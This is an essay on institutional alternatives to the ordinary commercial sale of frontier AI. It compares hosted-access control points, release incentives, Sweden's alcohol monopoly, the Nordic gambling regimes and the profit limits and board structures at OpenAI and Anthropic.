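# Institutional models for controlling the commercial deployment of frontier AI

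## How frontier AI is sold and where control can be applied

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, together with the software that serves it. People use such systems to write programs, answer questions, analyse documents and carry out long computer tasks. Few organisations can build one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten firms in the United States can do so, and that a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

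Most of these firms sell their systems much as other software companies do, and they earn more by selling more and sooner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $107 billion from the offering and accompanying private placements, a record according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed for a listing in June 2026 but later postponed it to 2027.

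Institutional models for controlling deployment are alternatives to ordinary commercial sale. They include a state-owned seller, a limit on investors' profit, supply to vetted customers only, a government licence, an AI model built by a public body, public ownership of an existing company, and a single developer shared by several countries. Each changes only part of ordinary sale, so it helps to know first how ordinary sale works.

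### What the customer buys

The valuable part of a frontier AI model is its weights, a file of billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights private and sell hosted access, which lets customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

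Companies usually sell consumers hosted access by subscription. ChatGPT's paid plans run from $20 to $200 a month, according to ITWeb's *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*. Of the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, only about 50 million subscribe, as Jacobs reported in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. OpenAI also sells advertising inside ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026).

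Businesses and software developers more often pay according to how much they use. Their programs call the model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider charges for each token, a small unit of text, code or images that the model reads or writes, as Hindustan Times explained in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence" and expects it to remain the substantial majority of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

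A business can also buy the same metered access through a cloud company, which rents out computing power in its data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude this way. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The three resellers also supply Anthropic with computing power, invest in it and compete with it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are hard to compare directly because the companies record partner sales differently. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic records the full $100 of a $100 cloud sale as revenue and lists the reseller's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only the portion it keeps from some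 partner sales.

The remaining form of supply is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer may still earn money by hosting it, but so may anyone else, and nobody needs the developer's cooperation to keep using a copy.

### The path of one request

Before an engineer in Lisbon can use Claude through Amazon's cloud, her employer has to pay for it, and the employer's bank or card company could decline the payment. The payment firm knows who is paying whom and how much, but not what the engineer types. It also cannot control people who use a free service, who make up roughly seventeen of every eighteen weekly ChatGPT users, according to Jacobs' figures.

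Her computer encrypts the request and sends it over several telecoms companies' networks. A network operator can block the service's internet addresses, but because the operator cannot read encrypted traffic, it has to block the whole service or none of it. A determined customer can often get around the block by routing traffic through another country.

At the data centre, the cloud host's software checks that the account is valid and within its limits. The host can close the account, or stop offering the model to anyone. The developer's safeguards, which also apply here, use training, filters and monitoring to stop a hosted model from helping with harmful requests. A filter can block a prompt before the model processes it, or an answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring lets the developer notice a harmful pattern across many requests and suspend the customer. This is much finer control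 than a bank or a telecoms company has, but it is far from complete, because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

The model then generates its answer, token by token, on specialised chips that may belong to another company. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, part of the Elon Musk group that runs the competing chatbot Grok, under a deal worth up to $120.5 billion. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Cancelling would reduce the capacity available to every Claude customer, rather than cut off a particular user such as the engineer in Lisbon, and Anthropic would have to move the work to its other suppliers. If nobody refuses, the answer goes back over the same networks and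 a meter adds its tokens to the employer's bill.

Governments have taken most interest in the companies that own the data centres. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that the law should treat these companies somewhat like banks and airlines, which already keep records, verify customers and turn some of them away. The companies would secure the models, record who uses how much computing power, verify customers and their activities, and cut off those who break the rules. Heim, Fist and colleagues thought billing records and basic hardware data would probably be enough to distinguish training a large model from serving one, and to measure its size. The same data would not show what went into the training or whether anybody ran a particular safety test. A data-centre owner could therefore refuse to host an unlicensed model but could not judge the engineer's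 request. Their American case study was a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They also thought the scheme needed many countries to join, since developers could otherwise move to data centres under looser rules.

All of this assumes that the weights stay on the servers where the developer put them. If someone runs a copy elsewhere, the developer and the authorised reseller are no longer involved, and neither is the payment firm if the new operator charges nothing. Leakage is supply or use outside the channel that an institution controls. It may involve a stolen or published weight file, a service run from another country, or distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to reproduce some of its abilities without copying its weights.

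### Why serving a model costs money

A company that sells ordinary software can add a customer for almost nothing. *Cut Off*, by the policy writer Leicht, argues that frontier AI is different because every additional thousand tokens takes a substantial amount of scarce computing power. Leicht infers that a large market of eager buyers has much less bargaining power over an AI developer than it had over Microsoft.

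The accounts partly support Leicht's argument. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of its $16.29 billion revenue, down from 88 cents a year earlier. OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion on $13.07 billion, or 57 cents per dollar, though differences in bookkeeping make this a rough comparison. Anthropic's latest cost share looks closer to a software company's than Leicht's argument would suggest.

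But these are averages, and the marginal cost is the cost of the next request. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that demand exceeds its computing power, and when it runs short it buys extra capacity at a higher price per unit. It also uses one shared pool of computing power for everything, and Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers takes at most 27% of it. The marginal cost of an answer therefore includes the value of whatever else those chips would have done, such as serving another customer or training the next model. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% against Opus 5, which is hard to reconcile with Leicht's claim that frontier capability only gets more expensive. So far, however, such efficiency gains have not outpaced demand.

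A copy of the weights, by contrast, costs about as much as storing and sending a large file. Someone who obtains one gets the product of the whole training budget nearly free, but still needs the same chips as everyone else to run the model. A hosted seller has to ration use anyway, and can control it by counting tokens, setting quotas and cutting people off, but nobody can ration copies of a file that is already in circulation.

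### When a firm gains by releasing too early

The case against ordinary sale fits in one line. Suppose a developer has a finished model and could release it now or spend another month testing it. Releasing a month earlier earns the firm *m*. It also adds a probability *p* of some harm *H*, of which the firm would pay only a share *s*, through damages, fines and lost business. A firm that looks only to its own money releases early if

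*m* > *p* · *s* · *H*

Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is $1 billion, *p* is 1%, *H* is $500 billion and *s* is 5%. The firm expects to pay 0.01 × 0.05 × $500 billion, or $0.25 billion, which is less than *m*, so it releases. Society expects to lose 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion. With the other values unchanged, the firm would wait only if the added risk rose above 4% or its share of the harm rose above 20%.

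Of the four quantities, *m* is the easiest to check. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.96 billion, or roughly $5.7 billion a month, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. In the first half of the year, it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, it would keep about $3.7 billion a month. A month's head start for one new model is worth only a fraction of that, so $1 billion is plausible for a successful release and probably too high for a routine one.

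The share *s* is much harder to estimate, because no court has ever had to apportion the losses from a catastrophe of this kind. It is likely to be well below one, because victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer was at fault, and shareholders can lose no more than their shares. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, was in effect an attempt to raise *s*. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the state's attorney general seek damages from those who failed to.

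Rivals make the problem worse in two ways. A firm that waits may lose customers as well as a month of sales, which raises *m*. And if a competitor has already released something similar, one more release adds little to *p*. Every firm can then truthfully call its contribution small while the industry moves too fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

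Real firms differ somewhat from the firm in the inequality. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic also delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This is some evidence that directors count harm the company would never pay for. In the invented example, they would have to count at least another 15% of *H* to change the decision, and outsiders cannot observe how much they count.

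### The case for ordinary sale

The inequality leaves out the benefit to users. If a month's earlier access is worth *u* to them, beyond what they pay, early release is good for society whenever *m* + *u* is greater than *p* · *H*. In the example, users would have to gain more than $4 billion, which is quite possible with hundreds of millions of them. A firm that ignores most of *H* also ignores most of *u*, so a profit-seeking seller can supply too little as well as release too soon. Any institution that slows release is therefore responsible for the benefits people miss as a result.

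Leicht argues that wide access lets start-ups find uses that no planner would have thought of, and lets defenders repair their systems before attackers strike. He expects narrow access to leave countries without frontier AI poorer and less safe than those with it. His defence examples can also support narrower access, however, because he accepts that developers have good reason to give some dangerous capabilities to defenders first.

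Another argument is that profit pays for safety work. Testing, monitoring and research on safeguards need expensive staff and the same scarce chips as a developer's other work, and a developer without revenue would need other funding. Revenue can fund this work, but developers do not have to spend it on safety. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the leading developers "cannot stop and harvest" because competition pushes them to put every dollar into the next training run. Their precedent is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its earnings on staying ahead, and needed rescuing by 1980.

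Competition also benefits users, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo stress. Customers can switch models by changing little more than their settings, so no developer can charge what its model is worth, and most of the value goes to users. Cheap open-weight models limit prices further. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. A single state seller or licensed monopoly would remove some of this pressure on prices and concentrate a great deal of power. But the argument holds better for models than for the chips they run on, where the two economists find that a few suppliers have strong market power. The rivalry that keeps prices down also raises *m*, so a reform that lowers *m* will tend to weaken the pressure on prices.

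### Four questions for any alternative

When frontier AI is sold in the ordinary way, a company owns the weights and shareholders own the company. The owner, or whoever votes on the owner's behalf, usually decides when a model is ready to release.

Anthropic's shareholders have a claim on whatever surplus remains after cloud companies and chip suppliers have taken their share. A non-profit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it, a rule known as the non-distribution constraint. This rule weakens the private reward for a larger *m*, though managers may still want growth for other reasons.

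Access arrangements differ in who may receive the system. A commercial seller serves almost anyone who pays and accepts its terms. Under approved-customer access, only users vetted by the developer or a government get the model. A distribution licence instead applies to the supplier, giving it a public authority's permission to supply a model to the public or to named recipients.

Ordinary sellers rely on guarded servers, account checks and safeguards to prevent leakage. They have a commercial motive to do so, because a customer with a free copy stops paying. A public institution would need the same defences but might not have the same motive. It would also have to deal with equally capable models from suppliers it does not control, which securing its own weights cannot prevent.

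## Swedish alcohol shops and Nordic online gambling monopolies

A seller that earns nothing extra from selling more has no money to gain by releasing a product early, so its *m* in the inequality above is close to zero. Sweden has run such a seller, Systembolaget, since 1955. This state company has the exclusive right to sell spirits, wine and strong beer for drinking at home. Supermarkets may sell only weaker drinks, such as beer of up to 3.5% alcohol. Sweden, Norway and Finland also gave a few companies exclusive rights over gambling. Internet sales challenged those rights much more than the alcohol monopoly, because an online casino has no goods to store or deliver.

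### How Systembolaget works

State ownership alone does not remove the profit motive. *In Sweden we have a System* (Rask, 2025) describes how the Swedish crown ran distilleries in the eighteenth century and encouraged people to buy from them because the treasury wanted the money. Today's monopoly is based on "disinterest", the principle of taking private profit out of the alcohol trade so that nobody has a reason to push sales. Until 1955 Sweden also rationed alcohol and recorded purchases.

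The Swedish state owns all of Systembolaget, through the Ministry of Finance. According to the owner's instruction, published by Systembolaget (2022), the monopoly limits harm by keeping private profit out of retail and by restricting availability through opening hours, shop locations and refusals to serve. Systembolaget states in its financial targets that it must never drive growth in volume or turnover. At least 80% of any profit goes to the state as a dividend.

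According to Systembolaget's *Responsibility Report 2025*, no shop or head-office department has a sales target, and staff never try to sell customers more than they meant to buy. Systembolaget also has no drinks advertising, promotional deals or bonus schemes. It applies the same markup rules to every supplier and sets the markup mainly to cover its handling costs.

The accounts show how little is left over. Systembolaget's *Bokslutskommunikén 2025*, its year-end report, gives net sales of SEK 39,046 million (roughly $4 billion) and a profit after tax of SEK 24 million:

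24 ÷ 39,046 = 0.06%

In 2024 the margin was 0.84%, helped by the sale of a property. The 0.06% figure slightly understates the margin because net sales include alcohol duty, which the company only passes on. Operating costs of SEK 4,721 million were 19.3% of revenue without duty, so that revenue was about SEK 24.5 billion and the duty about SEK 14.6 billion. Excluding the duty raises the margin to only 0.1%.

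Customers paid SEK 48.7 billion including value added tax, according to Konkurrensverket's *Övervakning av det svenska detaljhandelsmonopolet för alkoholdrycker* (2026), the Swedish competition authority's report on the monopoly. Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough split of each 100 kronor that a customer spends:

| Where the money goes | Kronor |
|---|---|
| Value added tax | 20 |
| Alcohol duty | 30 |
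| Suppliers | 40 |
| Systembolaget's running costs and profit | 10 |

Systembolaget's profit is about 0.05 of the last 10 kronor. The state has a large financial interest in alcohol, but nearly all of it comes from taxes that it could collect just as well from private shops.

Systembolaget's sales volume fell by 1.7% in 2025. The chief executive, Ann Carlsson Meyer, called the decline bad for the company's result and good for public health. It still put some strain on the company's finances. Return on equity was 1.4%, below the state's target of 5–15%. Systembolaget can't use promotions to raise sales as an ordinary shop would, so it has to cut costs or change its markup. It scheduled markup changes for March and September 2026.

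Systembolaget measures its age checks more closely than any other part of the system. Nobody under 20 may buy, and staff must ask for identification from anyone who looks younger than 25. To test this, the company sends in customers aged 20 to 24 and counts how often they have to show identification. In 2025 the figure was 98.2% in shops, 98.4% for home deliveries and 95.1% at the local agents who hand out orders in places without a shop. Checks on home deliveries can therefore be as reliable as checks in shops. The tests do not cover proxy buying, in which an adult buys for a teenager. Staff must refuse such sales when they suspect them, but test purchases by people old enough to buy cannot measure how many they miss.

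### The private companies behind the shop

Systembolaget makes no drinks. Before Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, another state company, Vin & Sprit, had exclusive rights to make spirits and import alcohol. Alkoholgranskningsmannen (2026), the drinks industry's own advertising watchdog, notes that EU membership ended those rights and that competition between private suppliers followed. In 2008 Sweden sold Vin & Sprit to the French drinks group Pernod Ricard, which presumably expected to make money from it.

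About 1,290 active suppliers now sell to the monopoly. Based on the split above, they received close to SEK 20 billion in 2025. Systembolaget's published sales by supplier total SEK 10.0 billion for spirits alone in 2024, at shop prices. These figures are sales rather than profits, but no rule limits suppliers' profits on them.

The state limits how Systembolaget chooses between products. The company's agreement with the Swedish government (Regeringen), set out in Regeringen's *Tillkännagivande av avtal mellan Systembolaget Aktiebolag och staten* (2019), bars it from favouring Swedish products. It may choose only on quality, particular risks of harm, customer demand and other business grounds, and it must give written reasons when it rejects a product. Systembolaget's *How to sell products in Sweden* states that producers cannot negotiate the purchasing terms and that a panel tastes candidates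 for the permanent range blind.

Suppliers can appeal Systembolaget's decisions to a separate board. The board recently overturned the rejection of ten products from one supplier because Systembolaget had not judged their quality objectively and transparently. Konkurrensverket also reports to the European Commission twice a year on whether the monopoly discriminates.

Systembolaget ranks the products in its permanent range twice a year, and their sales determine which ones stay. This range brings in 90% of its revenue. The rule is neutral, but it gives every supplier a strong reason to sell more. Systembolaget has a tool for detecting "support purchases", in which someone buys a product to lift its ranking. The profit motive has shifted from the retailer to its suppliers, which advertise under ordinary marketing law.

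### What would happen without the monopoly

No country has privatised a monopoly quite like Sweden's under conditions that researchers could copy, so the main studies rely on models. Norström and colleagues (2010, *Addiction*) compared replacing the monopoly with private specialist shops and replacing it with sales in grocery stores. They used earlier research to estimate how changes in prices, opening hours, the number of outlets and advertising would affect drinking, then used Swedish data to estimate the harm the extra drinking would cause.

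They expected specialist shops to increase consumption by 17%, leading to about 770 more deaths and 8,500 more assaults a year. They expected grocery sales to increase it by 37%, leading to about 2,000 more deaths and 20,000 more assaults a year. Using newer data and methods, Stockwell and colleagues (2018) estimated in *BMC Public Health* that consumption would rise by 20% with specialist shops and 31% with grocery sales.

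The two studies agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several researchers worked on both, and Systembolaget paid for the second. The monopoly also finances the annual survey of how much Swedes drink. It has a conflict of interest because its existence depends on the findings, though this does not make the research wrong, and the methods are open to inspection.

The models also change several things at once, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the institution. Most of the extra drinking in them comes from more shops, longer hours and more promotion. Sweden could in principle cap all three while letting private companies run the shops, and neither estimate isolates the effect of removing the profit motive.

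In 2000 Systembolaget began an experiment, opening on Saturdays in some counties but not in others. Norström and Skog compared the two groups and found that Saturday opening raised sales by nearly 4%, with no clear change in assaults. Availability evidently affects drinking, although adding one day a week is a much smaller change than moving to a fully private market. The fall in Swedish drinking since 2004 is weaker evidence of the monopoly's effect, because the monopoly also existed before the decline.

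### When customers buy from another country

The first big challenge to Sweden's alcohol retail monopoly came from Harry Franzén, a shopkeeper who deliberately sold wine without a licence on 1 January 1995, the day Sweden joined the EU. He argued in court that the monopoly broke the EU's rules on free movement of goods. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that Sweden could keep an exclusive retailer for a public-interest aim, provided the retailer did not discriminate against products from other member states. But the court struck down the burdensome licences that Sweden required of importers.

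Butler (2022), in *Alcoholic Goods and Sweden*, calls the Franzén judgment badly reasoned and doubts that Systembolaget can keep relying on it. Butler argues that the court invented the public-interest aim, never defined it, and has since judged related cases under the ordinary free-movement rules, which are harder for a monopoly to satisfy. But the court has not formally overruled Franzén, and the Swedish government still treats the retail monopoly as lawful.

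Distance selling weakened the monopoly more in practice. Klas Rosengren and others ordered Spanish wine for delivery to Sweden, and customs seized it. Sweden defended its ban on private imports as a way of protecting young people. In 2007 the court rejected this defence because the ban also applied to adults and Sweden could check ages in less restrictive ways. In another judgment that year, the court confirmed that buyers could have independent carriers bring the alcohol into Sweden. The rulings left Sweden's retail monopoly in place but allowed residents to order alcohol from elsewhere in the EU.

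The courts then had to decide when a foreign web shop counts as selling in Sweden. Systembolaget sued Winefinder, whose Danish company sold wine online to Swedish customers and had it delivered to their homes. The Swedish Supreme Court ruled for Winefinder in 2023. A seller could therefore aim its website at Swedes without breaching the retail monopoly, as long as it made the sale from Denmark.

Systembolaget has responded partly by copying its online rivals. Its agreement with the state lets it sell at a distance, and customers can now order the entire range for delivery to a shop, an agent or their home. It has so far kept most of its market despite competition from web sellers. Its share of all alcohol drunk in Sweden was 72.0% in 2024, up from 70.5% the year before, and Systembolaget (2026) gives a preliminary figure of about 72% for 2025. Only part of the other 28% is leakage, since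 it includes drinks served in restaurants and weak beer from supermarkets.

The Swedish parliament has since made an exception to Systembolaget's monopoly, allowing small producers to sell limited amounts of alcohol directly to visitors in a six-year trial that began in June 2025. By the end of April 2026, 178 producers had permits. Butler had warned that such farm sales would discriminate against foreign producers and could undo the whole monopoly. In its 2025 bill introducing the sales, *Bättre förutsättningar för besöksnäringen i fråga om småskalig produktion av alkoholdrycker*, the government argued that strict limits made them compatible with EU law. In a survey covering the second half of 2025, 2.3% of adults had bought alcohol this way in the past 30 days. These customers drank more than people who bought only from Systembolaget, but a single early survey cannot show that farm sales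 made them drink more.

### Gambling over the internet

Swedes can start playing on a Maltese casino site within minutes, whereas wine they order from Denmark has to be delivered and is subject to Swedish duty. This difference makes online gambling a closer comparison than alcohol for hosted AI, and it explains why the Nordic gambling monopolies fared worse than Sweden's alcohol monopoly.

Before 2019, Sweden reserved most gambling for the state company Svenska Spel, the horse-racing company ATG and charitable lotteries. Foreign sites took bets from Swedes anyway, and had about a quarter of the whole gambling market and a much larger share of online play. The government could not tax this play or make the sites check whether a customer had a gambling problem.

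Sweden therefore opened online casinos and betting to licensed private companies on 1 January 2019. A licensed site must verify each player's identity and check Spelpaus, a national register through which people can ban themselves from every licensed site. More than 100,000 people have used it. Licensees also pay gambling tax and may offer a bonus only the first time a customer plays.

The Swedish government wanted at least 90% of gambling to take place on licensed sites. Spelinspektionen, the Swedish gambling regulator, estimated the share at about 85% in 2024. For online casinos, where unlicensed sites attract players most strongly, the consultancy Copenhagen Economics estimated 72–78% in 2020 in a study for the online gambling companies' trade association. A low figure helps the association argue for lighter rules, while the regulator has some reason to prefer a high one. Neither can directly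 measure gambling on unlicensed sites.

Comparing these figures with those from before 2019 is also misleading. Many companies that had been outside the system applied for a licence, so the permitted share would have jumped even if no Swede had switched sites. The reform had the benefit of bringing those companies under Swedish identity checks and taxes, but it also let them advertise and compete for customers.

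Finland is also ending its monopoly on online casinos and betting. The monopoly, Veikkaus, requires customers to identify themselves and limits their losses. Foreign sites did not have to apply its limits, and Veikkaus's share of online gambling fell to around half. Veikkaus came out in favour of licensing in 2022. Finland started blocking payments to foreign gambling companies in 2023, but the government that took office that year chose to open the market. In December 2025, parliament passed a law that lets private companies offer online casinos and betting from July 2027. Veikkaus keeps its exclusive right to lotteries and to slot machines outside the home.

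Norway has kept its monopoly, which gives the state company Norsk Tipping almost all gambling except horse racing. It has also tried more ways of defending it than its neighbours:

- **Payments.** Since 2010, Norwegian banks have had to refuse payments to and from foreign gambling companies. The companies route money through intermediaries and change the account names, so the regulator has to keep finding new ones.
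- **Advertising.** Television channels broadcasting from abroad used to carry a great many gambling advertisements. Since 2021, the authorities have been able to order Norwegian distributors to stop them.
- **Websites.** Since January 2025, the regulator has been able to make internet providers block a site's name from resolving to its address. A player can get around this by changing a setting or using a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country.

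Direct pressure on a large company seems to have worked as well as any of these. The regulator threatened a subsidiary of Kindred, the group behind the Unibet betting site, with a fine of about NOK 1.2 million a day, and the subsidiary eventually stopped tailoring its sites to Norwegians. A listed company with licences elsewhere has a lot to lose by defying a government, whereas an anonymous site may have almost nothing to lose.

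In University of Bergen surveys, the share of Norwegians who were problem gamblers fell from 1.4% in 2019 to 0.6% in 2022. Website blocking cannot explain the fall, because it started later, and payment blocking had already been in place for nine years by the first survey. The advertising ban fits the timing better, but so does the pandemic. Norsk Tipping also tightened its own loss limits over these years, so the surveys cannot show how much any one measure contributed.

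### What carries over to hosted AI

Identity and age checks are the easiest of these controls to apply to AI. Hosted AI providers already check a user's account before answering, as licensed Swedish casinos do before taking a bet. Providers could also share a register like Spelpaus, Sweden's self-exclusion register for gamblers, so that if one suspended a customer for trying to build a weapon, the others could refuse the same person. Providers would then have to verify the identity of all users, including those who pay nothing, and somebody would have to hear appeals from people listed by mistake.

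A state seller could also copy Systembolaget's incentives by setting no sales targets, running no promotions and adding a fixed markup to the cost of computing. But Systembolaget can buy more wine when customers want it, whereas the chips that run frontier models are scarce. A price set only to cover costs would probably leave more requests than the seller could serve. The seller would then have to decide which customers to serve first, a power Systembolaget rarely needs.

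The private companies supplying a state shop are a harder problem. If it sold models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, those companies would still earn more when their models sold more, and would still race to build the next one. Ranking models by demand, as Systembolaget ranks wine, would reward them for both. The shop could refuse to stock a model it considered unsafe, which would put some pressure on developers because the shop would control a large market. But the shop would not control how fast they trained new models or what they used internally.

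Customs and excise controls barely carry over to AI. Even after Rosengren, a bottle has to cross a border in a vehicle, and duty makes up a large part of its price. An answer from a foreign AI model crosses the border as encrypted traffic and needs no carrier or warehouse. A government could tax foreign providers that have a business presence or paying customers in the country, much as Sweden taxes licensed casinos. It could also threaten to fine them, as Norway did with Kindred's subsidiary. Blocking payments would not stop people from using a free chatbot, and no blocking tool can stop someone from running a model they have already downloaded.

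Gambling also shows why a high permitted share can be misleading. People who have banned themselves from gambling through the Spelpaus register have a particular reason to look for an unlicensed site, and some of those sites advertise that they do not check the register. The people the control most needs to reach are therefore the most likely to leave the licensed market. Suppose one AI user in a thousand wants help with a serious crime, and all of these users switch to an uncontrolled model while everyone else stays. The permitted channel would keep 99.9% of users, but its controls would prevent none of those crimes.

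## Limits on profit at OpenAI and Anthropic

Systembolaget has no reason to push alcohol, but its private suppliers do. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the product themselves, tried to restrain their own profit motive. OpenAI began as a charity and later capped what its investors could earn. Anthropic never capped returns but gave an outside trust the power to choose most of its directors. Both have since raised very large sums from private investors, and OpenAI has dropped its cap.

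### Why a non-profit might wait

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gives the standard explanation for why anyone would choose this legal form. Donors who pay a relief organisation to feed people abroad cannot see whether the food arrives, so the owner of a for-profit relief company could deliver less and keep the difference. A non-profit's managers can draw reasonable salaries, but the non-distribution constraint bars them from keeping any surplus, so donors have more reason to trust them. Similarly, outsiders can't easily see how carefully a developer has tested an AI model.

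Hansmann also saw disadvantages in the non-profit form. A non-profit cannot sell shares, because shareholders would expect part of the surplus, so it struggles to raise capital. Its managers also have less reason to keep expenses down.

The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned the idea into a model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). A manager agrees a price with customers who cannot check quality in advance, then decides how much quality *q* to provide, at a cost of *c*(*q*). The manager also dislikes short-changing people, and each extra unit of quality spares the manager discomfort worth *b*. In a for-profit firm the manager keeps any savings as cash, and so raises quality until the next unit costs as much as the discomfort it prevents:

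*c*′(*q*) = *b*

In a non-profit, the manager can enjoy the savings only indirectly, through things like better offices or shorter hours. Suppose a dollar of surplus spent this way is worth only a fraction *d* of a dollar in cash. Skimping then brings a smaller reward, and the manager stops at a higher quality:

*d* · *c*′(*q*) = *b*, or *c*′(*q*) = *b* / *d*

If *c*(*q*) is *q*²/2, for example, quality is *b* in the for-profit firm and *b*/*d* in the non-profit, so the non-profit provides twice the quality when *d* is 0.5. A manager with no conscience has a *b* of zero and provides no extra quality in either firm. The constraint increases the effect of a conscience the manager already has, so the choice of manager matters a great deal.

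The same fraction fits into the release inequality. In the invented example, a month's early release earned $1 billion and carried an expected cost to the firm of $0.25 billion, so an ordinary firm released. A non-profit's manager releases early only if

*d* · *m* > *p* · *s* · *H*

With *d* at 0.2, the $1 billion counts as $0.2 billion. That is less than $0.25 billion, so the manager waits.

This result assumes that the manager personally feels the $0.25 billion in full, as a ruined reputation, a lost job or a bad conscience. If the harm only leads to damages that the organisation pays out of its surplus, then *d* shrinks both sides equally and the manager releases just as an ordinary firm would. A limit on profit therefore works best against harms that the people in charge would feel personally.

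### OpenAI's capped investors

OpenAI soon had the trouble raising capital that Hansmann described. Its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors would have lower caps. Any returns above the caps would go to the non-profit.

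Take an early investor who put in $10 million, with a cap of $1 billion:

| Value of the stake without a cap | Investor receives | Non-profit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |

The investor in the first row keeps a full share of every extra dollar the company earns, as an ordinary shareholder would. Once the stake reaches $1 billion, as in the other two rows, the investor has nothing more to gain. While OpenAI was worth too little for investors to reach their caps, the cap therefore barely weakened the case for releasing early. It determined the separate and important question of who would own the proceeds if AI became extremely valuable.

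A fixed cap can encourage haste, because an investor who expects to receive $1 billion and no more would rather have it in 2030 than in 2035. A cap that grows over time reduces this problem but gives investors more of the surplus. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times after ten years.

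### The board that could not keep its decision

The non-profit's directors had full legal control of the business, and in November 2023 they used it to dismiss Altman as chief executive. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

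Fortune compares the arrangement with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent board kept its powers after Unilever bought the company. The law professor Jesse Fried complained that those directors could act as they liked, even if it hurt Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. OpenAI's directors formally had a similar freedom. But their decision could achieve little without staff, who could take their knowledge to a company with plenty of chips.

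Money was probably part of the reason employees revolted. They held stakes in the for-profit subsidiary, and many were about to sell some of them in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The non-distribution constraint applied to the directors but not to the employees, whose cooperation the board needed. Employees also had non-financial reasons, such as loyalty to Altman and annoyance at a board that barely explained itself.

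The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. According to Fortune, safety concerns reportedly played some part in the dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded that the old board acted because of a breakdown of trust, not over product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Whatever the reason, the board's first attempt to use its legal power to replace the chief executive failed.

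### The 2025 recapitalisation

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

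Whether the foundation got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Call the company's eventual value *V* and the total that all capped investors could have taken *C*. Leaving aside the warrant and any later dilution, the old arrangement would have given the non-profit *V* − *C* once the caps were full, and the new one gives it 0.26*V*. The old arrangement is better for the non-profit only if

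*V* > *C* / 0.74, or about 1.35*C*

Suppose *C* is $1 trillion. If OpenAI ends up worth $1.2 trillion, the foundation gets $312 billion, compared with $200 billion under the cap. If OpenAI ends up worth $10 trillion, the foundation gets $2.6 trillion, compared with $9 trillion under the cap. The recapitalisation therefore gave the foundation more money in ordinary outcomes, but much less in the extreme ones the cap was designed for.

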